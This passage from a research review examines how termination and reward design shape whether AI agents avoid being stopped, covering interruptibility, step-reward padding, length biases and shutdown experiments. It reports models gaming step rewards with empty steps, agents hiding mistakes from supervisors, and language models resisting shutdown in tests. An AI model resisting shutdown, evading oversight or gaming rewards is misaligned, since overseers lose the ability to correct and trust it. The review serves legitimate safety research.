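An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off-switch alone, but for the same reason it fails to foresee that the whisky will impair it. A designer can get the desired behavior in both cases by recording the supervisor's override as a changed action and the whisky's effect as part of how the environment responds. This works only if the change depends solely on the state and the action the agent proposed, so it wouldn't work for the oversight task, where the supervisor examines what the policy would do in other states.

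The results are less reassuring for algorithms that search for a policy directly, such as A2C. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all of these algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. PPO, which trained several of the simulated robots discussed above, is in the same broad family.

### Stops as a teaching signal

Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is right and that the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption, but often the reward is wrong and the interruption is useful feedback. A passenger may well tell a driverless car to pull over because of how it drives, and an agent that learned nothing from the stop would keep driving the same way.

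Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer who keeps a running total of everything the agent does wrong. The agent can't see this total. At each step, the observer ends the episode with probability

1/(1 + exp(b − total cost so far))

where b sets the observer's patience. With b = 5, a flawless agent faces a 0.7 percent chance of being stopped at each step. The chance rises to 12 percent once the total reaches 3, and to 50 percent at 5. After a stop, the agent receives zero reward for the rest of the episode. The ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so Tennenholtz and colleagues are using a survival incentive to make the agent respect the observer's wishes. If the rewards were negative, the same setup would give the agent a reason to annoy the observer.

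Their algorithm estimates the hidden costs from when episodes ended and from the steps without a stop, which suggest that the total was still low. The agent receives the estimated total as part of its state, and the learner multiplies future value by the estimated probability that the observer doesn't stop the run. This probability works like the factor (1 − δ) that turned the walking robots' limits into possible endings, except that here the agent isn't given the limits.

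They tested it in a driving game where the agent earns reward for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked it when the car collected coins. The new method scored 8.7, compared with 5.3 for a standard learner and 5.9 for one that received a fixed penalty at each stop. In another version, five people marked the points in recorded drives where they would have ended the ride because of continual discomfort, and a model trained on 512 of these stops played the passenger. The scores, in the same order, were 8.3, 4.9 and 7.4. Adding a penalty based on the estimated costs raised the new method's score to 11.8 with the human-trained passenger but lowered it to 6.0 with the passenger that disliked coins.

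An intervention can teach an agent avoidance even when the episode continues. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a person watches a robot and takes over for a few steps when it does badly. The step just before each intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the agent learns to avoid whatever led the person to step in. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a crash. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake at the last moment, while penalising the intervention teaches it to avoid getting that close to a crash.

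To test this, they simulated experts who were poor at the task but good at noticing mistakes. Some usually stepped in when their own action looked better than the agent's by a set margin. Others, for comparison, stepped in at random. The table shows the results with the weakest experts, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's level. HG-DAgger is an existing method that imitates the expert's corrections.

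| Task | Expert's own level | Penalty, informed interventions | Penalty, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker2D | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

Informed interventions produced agents far better than the experts who supervised them. On the first two tasks, most of the benefit disappeared when the interventions came at random, so the agents must have learned from their timing. The Hopper result is less clear, since random interventions still led to a score of 75.1 and scores varied widely between runs. When real people supervised a robot arm, the agent learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes and succeeded in every test.

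For their mathematical analysis, Luo and colleagues use a reward of 1 for each step without an intervention and 0 otherwise. They note that this differs from their actual reward only by a constant and so doesn't change the result, which is true in the endless task they analyse but not when a robot can fall and end the episode. Take an agent that triggers an intervention on a tenth of its steps, at γ = 0.99. With rewards of 0 and −1, carrying on is worth −10, so an immediate fall, worth at most 0, would be better. With rewards of 1 and 0, carrying on is worth 90, so the agent should stay up. The Hopper learned well anyway, but a designer who copied the penalty into another episodic task might get an agent that ends its runs early.

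### Behaving well or escaping correction

Penalising interventions is meant to teach good behaviour, but the reward depends only on whether the supervisor intervenes. An agent can have fewer interventions by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes where the supervisor is less likely to notice them.

Suppose a robot can work at a bright bench, where its supervisor notices 90 percent of mistakes, or at a dim one, where the supervisor notices 10 percent. A careless policy makes a mistake on 20 percent of its steps and a careful one on 2 percent. With a penalty of 1 per intervention and γ = 0.99, the returns are as follows.

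| Policy | Bright bench | Dim bench |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | −18 | −2 |
| Careful | −1.8 | −0.2 |

What an agent learns depends on what it can influence. A careless robot gains about as much by changing benches as by learning to work carefully. Changing benches is probably much easier to learn, and once the robot has switched, careful work adds only 1.8 points. If it had to stay at the bright bench, careful work would be the only way to improve.

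Langlois and Everitt similarly distinguish two incentives that a learning algorithm can have. It has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that steer toward states where overrides constrain the agent less. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that avoid triggering the override in the current state, for instance by appearing acceptable to an overseer. Both incentives depend on whether the agent's choices affect the override and whether the learning rule takes that effect into account.

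Tennenholtz and colleagues write that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more. This is correct about the agent's own return, but whether the passenger also benefits depends on what causes the stops. In the driving game, the simulated passenger judges a fixed record of the car's behaviour. The car can't hide anything from the passenger or change its standards, so it can only reduce stops by driving in a way the passenger minds less. Agents can't hide their behaviour from the simulated experts of Luo and colleagues or change those experts' standards either. These experiments show that agents can learn a person's preferences from stops, but they don't test what an agent learns when it can also affect the supervision.

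A falling rate of interventions is thus weak evidence that an agent has learned the task. In the two-bench example, interventions would fall by almost 90 percent while the robot made as many mistakes as before. In the pen task, Luo and colleagues also measured success directly and found that it rose as interventions fell.

### Making every length pay the same

The approaches so far concern what an agent learns from an interruption. Another way to remove the incentive is to change the reward so that no episode length is better than any other. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). It reduces the reward for a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one run) if the agent has already chosen the same length in earlier runs.

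A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose a run can be short or long, and a perfect run of either length scores 1. In a series of ten runs, a run's score is multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier run of the same length. The agent has no memory of earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths and can only choose a long run with some fixed probability.

| Probability of a long run | Expected total over ten perfect runs |
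|---|---|
| 1 | 6.51 |
| 0.9 | 7.06 |
| 0.5 | 8.03 |

The best policy is to choose between the lengths by a coin toss and do the task as well as possible either way. Thornley and colleagues call an agent neutral if it chooses at random between the available lengths, and useful if it pursues its goal effectively given each length. The aim is an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer a good long run to a bad long run but have no preference between a long run and a short one, so it would have no reason to resist a shutdown that only changes the length.

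Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in gridworlds to be both useful and neutral, and describe the result as initial evidence that the method could work for advanced agents. In a follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network agents and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On tasks outside the training set, the DReST agents scored 11 percent higher on usefulness with PPO, and 18 percent higher with A2C, than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

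Cullen and colleagues then gave the language models a new kind of choice, in which they could give something up to influence when a shutdown happened. The table shows the results they reported for the models before and after DReST training.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 before, 0.30 after | 0.59 before, 0.01 after |
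| Llama | 0.42 before, 0.23 after | 0.53 before, 0.00 after |

The training clearly carried over to a situation the models hadn't practised, but its effect depends on how someone uses them. A program that always took the model's most likely choice would almost never influence the shutdown. With Qwen, a program that sampled from the model's probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, would still pay to influence it in about 30 percent of cases. A model with no preference about length should presumably never pay.

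*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the length of the run. Suppose the best short run collects one coin and the best long run collects five. An agent that always picks the long run and collects all five gets full marks, but so does one that picks each run half the time and collects three on average. An agent can therefore score high on usefulness while getting less done than an ordinary one, and someone who wants a long job finished may be unhappy with an agent that ends half its runs early.

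DReST favours no single run length, but it rewards an even mix of lengths more than an uneven one. If outside events cut nine runs in ten short, the expected total reward in the simplified example drops from 8.03 to 7.06. An agent that could remember its earlier runs and maximised reward over the whole series would therefore gain by preventing some of those interruptions. The gridworld agents can't exploit this if they have no memory of earlier runs, but it is unclear whether a more capable agent would learn the intended indifference to length or a preference for variety.

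## When rewards make a language model go on or stop

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can end its own episode by producing a special token that marks the end of the text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each answer as an episode. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode stops when the model produces the end token or uses up its token budget.

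The pole agent can end its episode only by failing, but a language model can stop after any token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out that the policy therefore determines how long the episode lasts, whereas in most older tasks the environment does.

Many systems now use a language model as an agent that works in turns. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to run code, reads the result and writes again. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the whole exchange as one episode, with a single reward assigned to its last token. The end token then ends only a turn. The episode ends when the agent submits its work, runs out of time or turns, or when the exchange becomes longer than the model can read at once.

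### When every reasoning step pays

The simplest reward for a mathematics problem is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives the model little information about which steps helped, so some researchers add a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning. If the scores are positive and training adds them up, each extra step increases the total reward. This creates an implicit survival bonus, as praise did for agents trained by people.

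Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model can learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote a few vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and then many steps that contained only a word or an emoji. Some of these scored as little as 0.12, but together the steps added up to a return of 146.42. A correct answer had a weight of 5 in their training settings, so 39 empty steps at 0.13 each would add more to the return than solving the problem.

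The table shows how the model did on MATH, a set of competition problems, when it always wrote its most likely next token.

| Reward used in training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Correct answer plus summed step scores | 11.16 |
| Correct answer plus clipped scores | 30.30 |
| Correct answer plus differenced scores | 30.68 |
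| Correct answer plus scores clipped, then differenced | 31.44 |

The result for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance collapsed later.

Clipping replaces a step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. Steps that score at least η earn 0 and the rest earn a penalty, so a model can't raise its return by padding its solution. But the penalties could create a termination incentive, since a model that is unlikely to solve a problem can avoid them by writing less. Gao and colleagues expect most steps to earn 0 under a suitable threshold, which would keep this incentive small.

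Differencing pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets nothing, and the one before it keeps its full score. Over K steps, the scores cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping:

(r_1 − r_2) + (r_2 − r_3) + … + r_{K−1} = r_1

A hundred extra steps therefore add nothing to the total. The two repairs together beat the correct-answer reward by less than one percentage point here, so they stopped the step scores from doing harm but didn't show much benefit from using them. Gao and colleagues also report improvements on the other models they tested, with one exception.

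They also tried simpler remedies on correct solutions they had padded themselves. A fixed penalty per step still left some padded solutions with a higher return than the originals. Such a penalty works only if it exceeds the reward for a padding step. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, an empty step that scores 0.13 still adds 0.03 to the return.

Summed scores can also teach a model to skip the calculations in a problem. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a training example with three steps of planning followed by six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. The nine scores add up to 2.54, but the three planning scores alone add up to 2.71. The model could therefore raise its return by planning without calculating, and the models trained on summed scores learned to do this. Their performance collapsed after 25 training steps. By training step 80, the average score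 on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30, compared with 39.5 for the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before training.

Cheng and colleagues instead made an answer worth as much as its worst step. If the worst step is step w, the return from step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

When the return is the minimum of the step scores, adding good steps can't raise it. With this return, the same model reached 49.3 using only step scores, and 53.3 when the researchers also checked the final answers to a tenth of the training problems. Checking final answers alone gave 48.3.

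Rewarding a model for its minimum step score gives it no incentive to continue, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. After about 270 training steps, models trained only on step scores began to give replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all, and the process reward model scored these highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model scoring each step without access to later ones, so its scores can't reflect whether a solution follows. The missing incentive to continue probably contributed. Checking some final answers helps with both problems, because an empty reply is never correct.

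In another variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other answers at every step. This penalised answers with many steps, regardless of how many tokens each step contained, so the model learned to write a single very long step.

### One reward at the end

If a model receives only a fixed reward for a correct final answer, with no discounting, a long correct answer has the same return as a short one. Yet answers often grow longer during such training. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee et al., 2025) attributes part of this growth to how PPO divides the final reward among the tokens.

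PPO estimates an advantage for each token, which says how much better or worse things went than expected. It starts from the change in estimated value at each step. With γ = 1, this change is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The advantage then adds up the current and later changes, multiplying by a factor λ for each step of delay:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

A common choice for λ is 0.95. So even without a discount on the reward itself, there is a discount inside the advantage estimate.

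Suppose the value estimate barely changes until the answer ends. Every δ is then close to zero except the last, which is the final reward minus the last value estimate. Call it R. The last token has an advantage of R, the one before it 0.95R, and a token 100 places earlier only about 0.006R. The advantages of a long answer add up to about R/(1 − λ), or 20R, however long the answer is. PPO programs usually average over the T tokens of the answer, and training tries to reduce the negative of this average, the loss:

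loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

The table gives the loss for a wrong answer with R = −0.5 and a correct one with R = 1.

| Tokens in the answer | Loss if wrong | Loss if correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.099 | −0.199 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | −0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

Wrong answers therefore have a lower loss when they are long, and correct answers have a lower loss when they are short. Each update makes the tokens of a wrong answer less likely, but it has a smaller effect on each token when the answer is long, so short wrong answers should disappear faster than long ones.

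The effect requires both the discount and the average. At λ = 1, every token has an advantage of R, so the average is R at any length. Without the average, the total is about 20R for any long answer. The formula also leaves out changes in the value estimate before the end, and these changes could outweigh the small remaining term in very long answers.

Discounting the reward itself also favours late penalties and early rewards, as in the older version of the pole task, but it changes the objective. Fatemi and colleagues advise against discounting because the model may need a long chain of reasoning. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 that arrives after 10,000 tokens is worth about 0.00005 at the start.

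To test their explanation, the researchers trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed to solve. Every answer scored −0.5, so a longer answer earned no more than a short one. The answers still grew longer as the loss fell. This is good evidence that longer answers don't necessarily reflect better reasoning, although the test used only one model and four problems.

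Fatemi and colleagues then trained the same model on eight problems that it could solve at least occasionally, as they recommend. Its average answer on four benchmarks shrank from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 percent. The reward had no penalty for length, but they chose which saved version of the model to report partly because its answers were short.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

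Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, has no λ. It samples several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The original version then divides each token's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token counts for −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens and for −0.001 in one of 1,000. Here too, training discourages wrong answers less when they are long and encourages correct answers more when they are short.

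Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each version, answers grew longer at first under both. With GRPO they kept growing even after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made wrong answers much shorter. They also found that all five open-source PPO programs they checked divide by answer length, though the PPO formula doesn't include this division. The PPO result above depends on this same averaging.

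Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more terms in the sum, so dividing by length doesn't necessarily shrink the total. They are right about the total, but the push on each token still gets weaker, as Liu and colleagues describe. Fatemi and colleagues offer another reason why answers grow longer. When the model finishes a wrong answer, training makes the end token less likely along with the rest. Replacing any other token may leave the length unchanged, but without the end token the model has to keep writing.

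Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that wrong answers contribute significantly to the growth in output length. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both correct and incorrect answers than when it learned only from correct ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that weights each answer as a whole instead of token by token.

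GRPO can also make answers much shorter. When Fatemi and colleagues used it on four olympiad problems that the model couldn't solve, every answer in a group got the same reward, so every advantage was zero and training could only reduce the penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens per answer, probably because longer answers incur more of this penalty. PPO had made the same model write more on problems it couldn't solve, so failure alone doesn't determine whether answers get longer or shorter.

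The PPO and GRPO length biases come from how the algorithms turn the reward into updates. They aren't survival incentives in the reward itself, which is the same for a correct answer of any length. The collapse instead comes from the penalty for departing from the original model, which is part of the training objective.

### Finishing a task and prolonging it

If a language model receives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, with no discounting or per-step reward, its expected return equals its probability of producing a correct result. If 2,000 more tokens of checking would raise that probability from 60 to 70 percent, the model should write them. If more text can't change the result, continuing and stopping have the same expected return.

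Designers who want shorter answers therefore have to penalize length. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a penalty per step can make a model stop before it has solved the problem. The agent that crashed to escape a step penalty had the same incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each token carries a penalty of 0.0001, and a problem needs 5,000 tokens. The penalty for a full attempt is 0.5, so the model earns more on average by giving up at once on any such problem that it would solve less than half the time.

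Other schemes do not use a fixed penalty per token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any answer above a token limit and lowers the limit between rounds of training. *T²PO* (2026) describes a reward that compares answers to the same question, favours shorter correct answers and penalises long wrong ones.

A reward for a correct result gives the model an incentive to avoid being stopped early. Suppose a coding agent would fix a bug in 80 percent of its runs if no one stopped it, and each run scores 1 for a fix and 0 otherwise. Now suppose someone stops 30 percent of the runs before the agent submits anything. If the stops are unrelated to the difficulty of the bug, the expected return is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. An action that prevented every stop would raise it to 0.8, so the agent could gain up to 0.24 by taking it.

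The coding agent has a reason to keep running only as a means to finish its task. Unlike the pole agent, it loses nothing if someone stops it after it has submitted its work. It also loses nothing by submitting equally good work sooner, or by being stopped during a task it has no chance of completing. Shutdown tests are needed to find out whether trained models act on this reason to keep running.

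### Agents that stop too soon or keep going

Agents often fail to finish even when finishing is the only way to earn a reward. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max had to carry out a research task on its own. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had produced a hypothesis but no experiment. It then wrote that it was ready for the next instruction and ended the run, receiving a reward of 0. The model may have carried over a habit from conversation, where handing the task back to the user is normal.

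*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists this fault as premature termination. It also lists an opposite fault, "termination miss", in which the agent has given its final answer but goes on reasoning or calling tools. A reward based only on the result may not discourage this.

Designers can also control stopping from outside the model. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests a rule that an agent must have evidence for its result before it can end a run. In runs that started from partly completed tasks, 40 of 66 ended early without adequate evidence under an ordinary controller, and none of 66 did under the rule. The rule applies while the agent is running and doesn't change what training rewards.

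Training could instead reward progress on each turn. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACE* that a failed run may contain many useful actions, which a reward based only on the outcome discourages as much as the mistake that caused the failure. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several methods that score individual turns, including one that combines each turn's own feedback with a share of the final result.

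If training adds up positive scores for each turn, an agent could raise its total with useless tool calls, much as the mathematics models padded their answers. Tao and colleagues guard against this with a reward component that telescopes across redundant calls. The middle terms cancel, as they do with the differenced step scores, so repeating a search that finds nothing new shouldn't increase the total.

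### What an unfinished run is worth

Long agent runs are expensive, so researchers have begun to cut some of them short during training. *StopLoss* (2026) is about teaching agents to predict failure and stop by themselves. Other methods use a separate program that stops runs and must then assign a reward to each unfinished one. A reward of zero would create the incentive described above to avoid being stopped.

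*Divergent Paths* (2026) uses a second model to predict whether a run will succeed. If the prediction is confident enough in either direction, training stops the run and uses the predicted outcome as its reward. This resembles bootstrapping at a time limit. In the coding example, accurate predictions would give stopped runs an average reward of 0.8, the same as finished ones, so the agent would gain nothing by preventing a stop.

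In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped coding runs after a fixed number of turns. A judge model scored the unfinished work on criteria written for each task, such as whether the agent had found the relevant code or tested its changes. Qwen 3.5 9B solved 51.6 percent of the test problems after training on these shortened runs, compared with 49.7 percent after training on complete runs. Training on the shortened runs also used 52.7 percent fewer tokens.

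The agent no longer had to submit a solution to earn a reward, so the cutoff didn't count as a failure. But the judge's scores agreed with the test results on only about 60 to 65 percent of the pairs of runs that Yao and colleagues compared. An agent trained this way has less reason to avoid being stopped but a new incentive to look as if it is making progress at the cutoff.

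## Whether avoiding the end of an episode becomes resistance to shutdown

An agent that learns to keep a pole up has learned to postpone the end of an episode. It is tempting to infer that such an agent would also try to keep its owner from switching it off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) makes this step when it explains why a power-seeking system would avoid shutdown. Its example is an agent trained in an open-ended game, which will probably avoid actions that end the game because it can't affect its reward afterwards. Written out, the inference has four premises:

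1. During training, the end of an episode cuts off reward.
2. The agent's actions affect when the end comes.
3. Learning reinforces the actions that delay it.
4. What the agent learns this way carries over to people stopping it after training.

If all four are true, trained agents will tend to avoid interruption even though nobody gave them a self-preservation objective.

### Where training rewards delay

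The first three premises hold for some kinds of training and fail for others.

| Kind of training | Does an ending cut off reward? | Can the agent affect when it comes? | Does learning favour delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with positive rewards, where a fall ends the episode | yes | yes | yes |
| Running robot with episodes of fixed length | yes, but always at the same step | no | no |
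| Penalty for each step until a goal | no, it cuts off penalties | yes | no, it favours finishing |
| Language model, positive step scores added up | yes | yes | yes |
| Language model, one reward for a correct result | only before the result is in | yes | only while more work helps |
| Copying recorded actions or text | there is no reward | yes | no |

The last two rows describe most language models, which learn first by copying human text and then from rewards, often a single reward for a correct result.

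The premises can also hold for one kind of ending and fail for another within the same training run. A Hopper's actions affect when it falls, but not when an engineer closes the simulator. If no training run contained a shutdown that the agent could prevent, training can't have reinforced preventing one. Any tendency to resist shutdown would have to come from what the agent learned about falls, lava or unfinished answers, so the argument depends mostly on whether that learning carries over to shutdown.

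### Falling torsos, lava and stop buttons

A Hopper's episode ends when its torso leans too far, so the policy learns to react to the lean. A shutdown notice doesn't resemble a leaning torso. A walking controller can't even receive such a notice if its only inputs are a joystick command and its own joint and body readings.

An agent that sees a screen could at least see a stop button. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. Hitting lava or a monster ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward, as *CoinRun* (2023) describes. Suppose someone adds a stop button to a level after training. The agent may jump over the button if it is orange and ripples like lava, or run into it if it is round and gold like the coin. Either way, the agent would be reacting to the button's appearance, since it has had no chance to learn what the button does.

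In CoinRun, reaching the coin ends the level, as dying does, so an agent that avoided every ending would score nothing. Training can therefore produce an aversion only to particular endings, not to endings in general. In the Hopper task, every ending before the time limit is a failure, so an agent that learned to avoid endings would do as well in training as one that learned to stay upright.

When several goals fit the training, an agent may learn an unintended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents had learned something closer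 to going right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent remains capable in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the training reward.

This result makes it more plausible that a learned aim can persist in a new environment. It also shows that the aim is hard to infer from the reward. An agent trained not to fall might carry over only a habit of staying upright, which would give it no reason to avoid a stop button.

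Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the case of survival because it involves keys, which are useful only as a means to reward. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing and the delay would lower a discounted return. An agent might similarly keep avoiding an ending when it has nothing left to gain. The comparison is limited, however, because a key looks the same in both environments, whereas a shutdown looks nothing like a fall.

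More varied training changes which behavior carries over to new settings. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. In mazes, however, agents kept using location as a guide until the region that could contain the reward was quite large. By analogy, including a few interruptions in training might strongly affect how an agent responds to later ones, for better or worse depending on how the learning rule records them.

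### A proof about new situations

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, model the move to a new situation mathematically. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward for each state. This goal can differ from the reward used in training, as long as it is training-compatible, meaning that the trained agent's actions in the states it visited during training are the best ones according to the goal. In CoinRun, rewarding the coin and rewarding the end of the level are both training-compatible.

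The agent is then in a state it has never visited. One action shuts it down by leading to a terminal state, which gives its reward once. The other actions lead to new states, some of which the agent can revisit repeatedly. Let s be one of these revisitable states, and let V be the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. If the agent can move to s immediately and stay there, V is 100 at γ = 0.99.

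Suppose V is above 1 and the goal makes shutdown the best action. Then

r(terminal) ≥ V · r(s)

so the terminal state must have a higher reward than s. Now swap the two rewards. Going to s is worth V · r(terminal), which is more than the r(s) that shutdown now gives, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swapped goal is still training-compatible, because the agent visited neither state in training. If there are n states like s, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoidance, which is 90 percent when n is 9.

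Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like to see relaxed:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from all the training-compatible ones.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The proof doesn't depend on how episodes ended in training, so it would apply even to an agent whose training gave it no survival incentive, provided the agent learned a goal of the required kind. It is related to the argument that endings close off options, and it gives a separate reason to expect shutdown avoidance. It doesn't show that a habit of avoiding falls becomes a habit of avoiding shutdown.

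The sign of the reward still matters, but the relevant reward is now the one in the learned goal. If the new states had negative rewards, revisiting one would multiply a penalty, and the same swap would favour shutdown. The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is also doubtful. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Both choices fitted the training, so the learning process strongly favoured one goal in a way that a random draw would not reflect. Nobody knows which way such biases would push a large system facing shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that the result is analytic, not experimental, and that whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost is an open question.

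### An ending is not a deletion

Unlike a shutdown, which may be permanent, the end of a training episode is followed by another run of the same program. The standard agent in *CoinRun* trained for 200 million steps on levels of at most 1,000 steps, so it went through at least 200,000 endings. After each one, the same network started another level, and the training algorithm kept adjusting it based on what had happened. Nothing in the training data depended on whether the policy itself would continue to exist, so the policy can't have learned anything about that from the rewards.

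Training also couldn't easily teach a policy about its own deletion, because a policy can't learn from being deleted. Martin and colleagues observe the same of AIXI and its own death. A designer could simulate deletion and penalise it, but that would add a self-preservation objective to the reward, and the argument is supposed to work without one.

This objection defeats the idea that an agent learns to fear deletion by going through many episode endings. It is weaker against the narrower claim that an agent learns to avoid being stopped partway through a task. Such a stop makes the agent lose the rest of the task, just as an early episode ending does. A survival incentive that carried over from training should therefore make the agent avoid stops during rewarding work, but it shouldn't make the agent avoid a permanent stop more than a temporary one, or care what happens to it between tasks.

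A system that understands language could work out that deletion would prevent it from acting later. It might then resist because of some goal, but the resistance would come from its reasoning about deletion, not from the episode endings in its training.

### What reward leaves behind

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training. On this view, people mistake the role of reward when they explain shutdown avoidance, as they often do, by saying that an agent wants reward and can't collect it when switched off. For example, an agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin learns to recognise trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin. It had no thoughts about reward for the training to strengthen, so it has no particular reason to seize the button that delivers the reward.

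Turner's claim is about methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment. He allows that trained agents may come to value reward to some extent, and says he hasn't analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change this. Within that scope, his argument removes one reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown. A Hopper agent has learned to put its foot in the right place, and it would be a mistake to predict its reaction to a power switch from the reward it would lose.

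However, a policy can avoid interruption without representing reward, shutdown or itself. Suppose the trash robot has learned to go around anything between it and the bin. If a supervisor steps in front of it to reach the off switch, the robot goes around her too, and so avoids being stopped. Turner himself defines a reward optimiser by its choices, and says that an agent can be one without explicitly representing reward.

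This reply supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. If the robot avoids being stopped only by going around obstacles, the supervisor can stop it with a radio signal. To avoid many kinds of stop, including new ones, the robot would need either a wide range of learned habits or some way of recognising what the stops have in common.

Turner's argument is also compatible with an agent that values getting trash into bins and can plan. Such an agent might keep people away from the off switch because it can't put trash away while it is off. It would be trying to finish its work, and the training reward would matter only because it had shaped the agent's values.

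### Telling a language model to stop

A language model can read a shutdown notice it has never seen before and relate it to its task, so it is a better test than a Hopper of whether avoiding the end of an episode carries over to resisting shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that some models interfered with their own shutdown. In the published version, the researchers gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

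An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the instruction explicitly applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task, but only 2 percent of the time when it explicitly took priority over all others.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built five versions of a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each.

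| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown arrives before the model can submit its answers | 7% |
| As above, with advance notice that it must comply | 84% |
| As above, but stating that shutdown comes before the task and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown arrives after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

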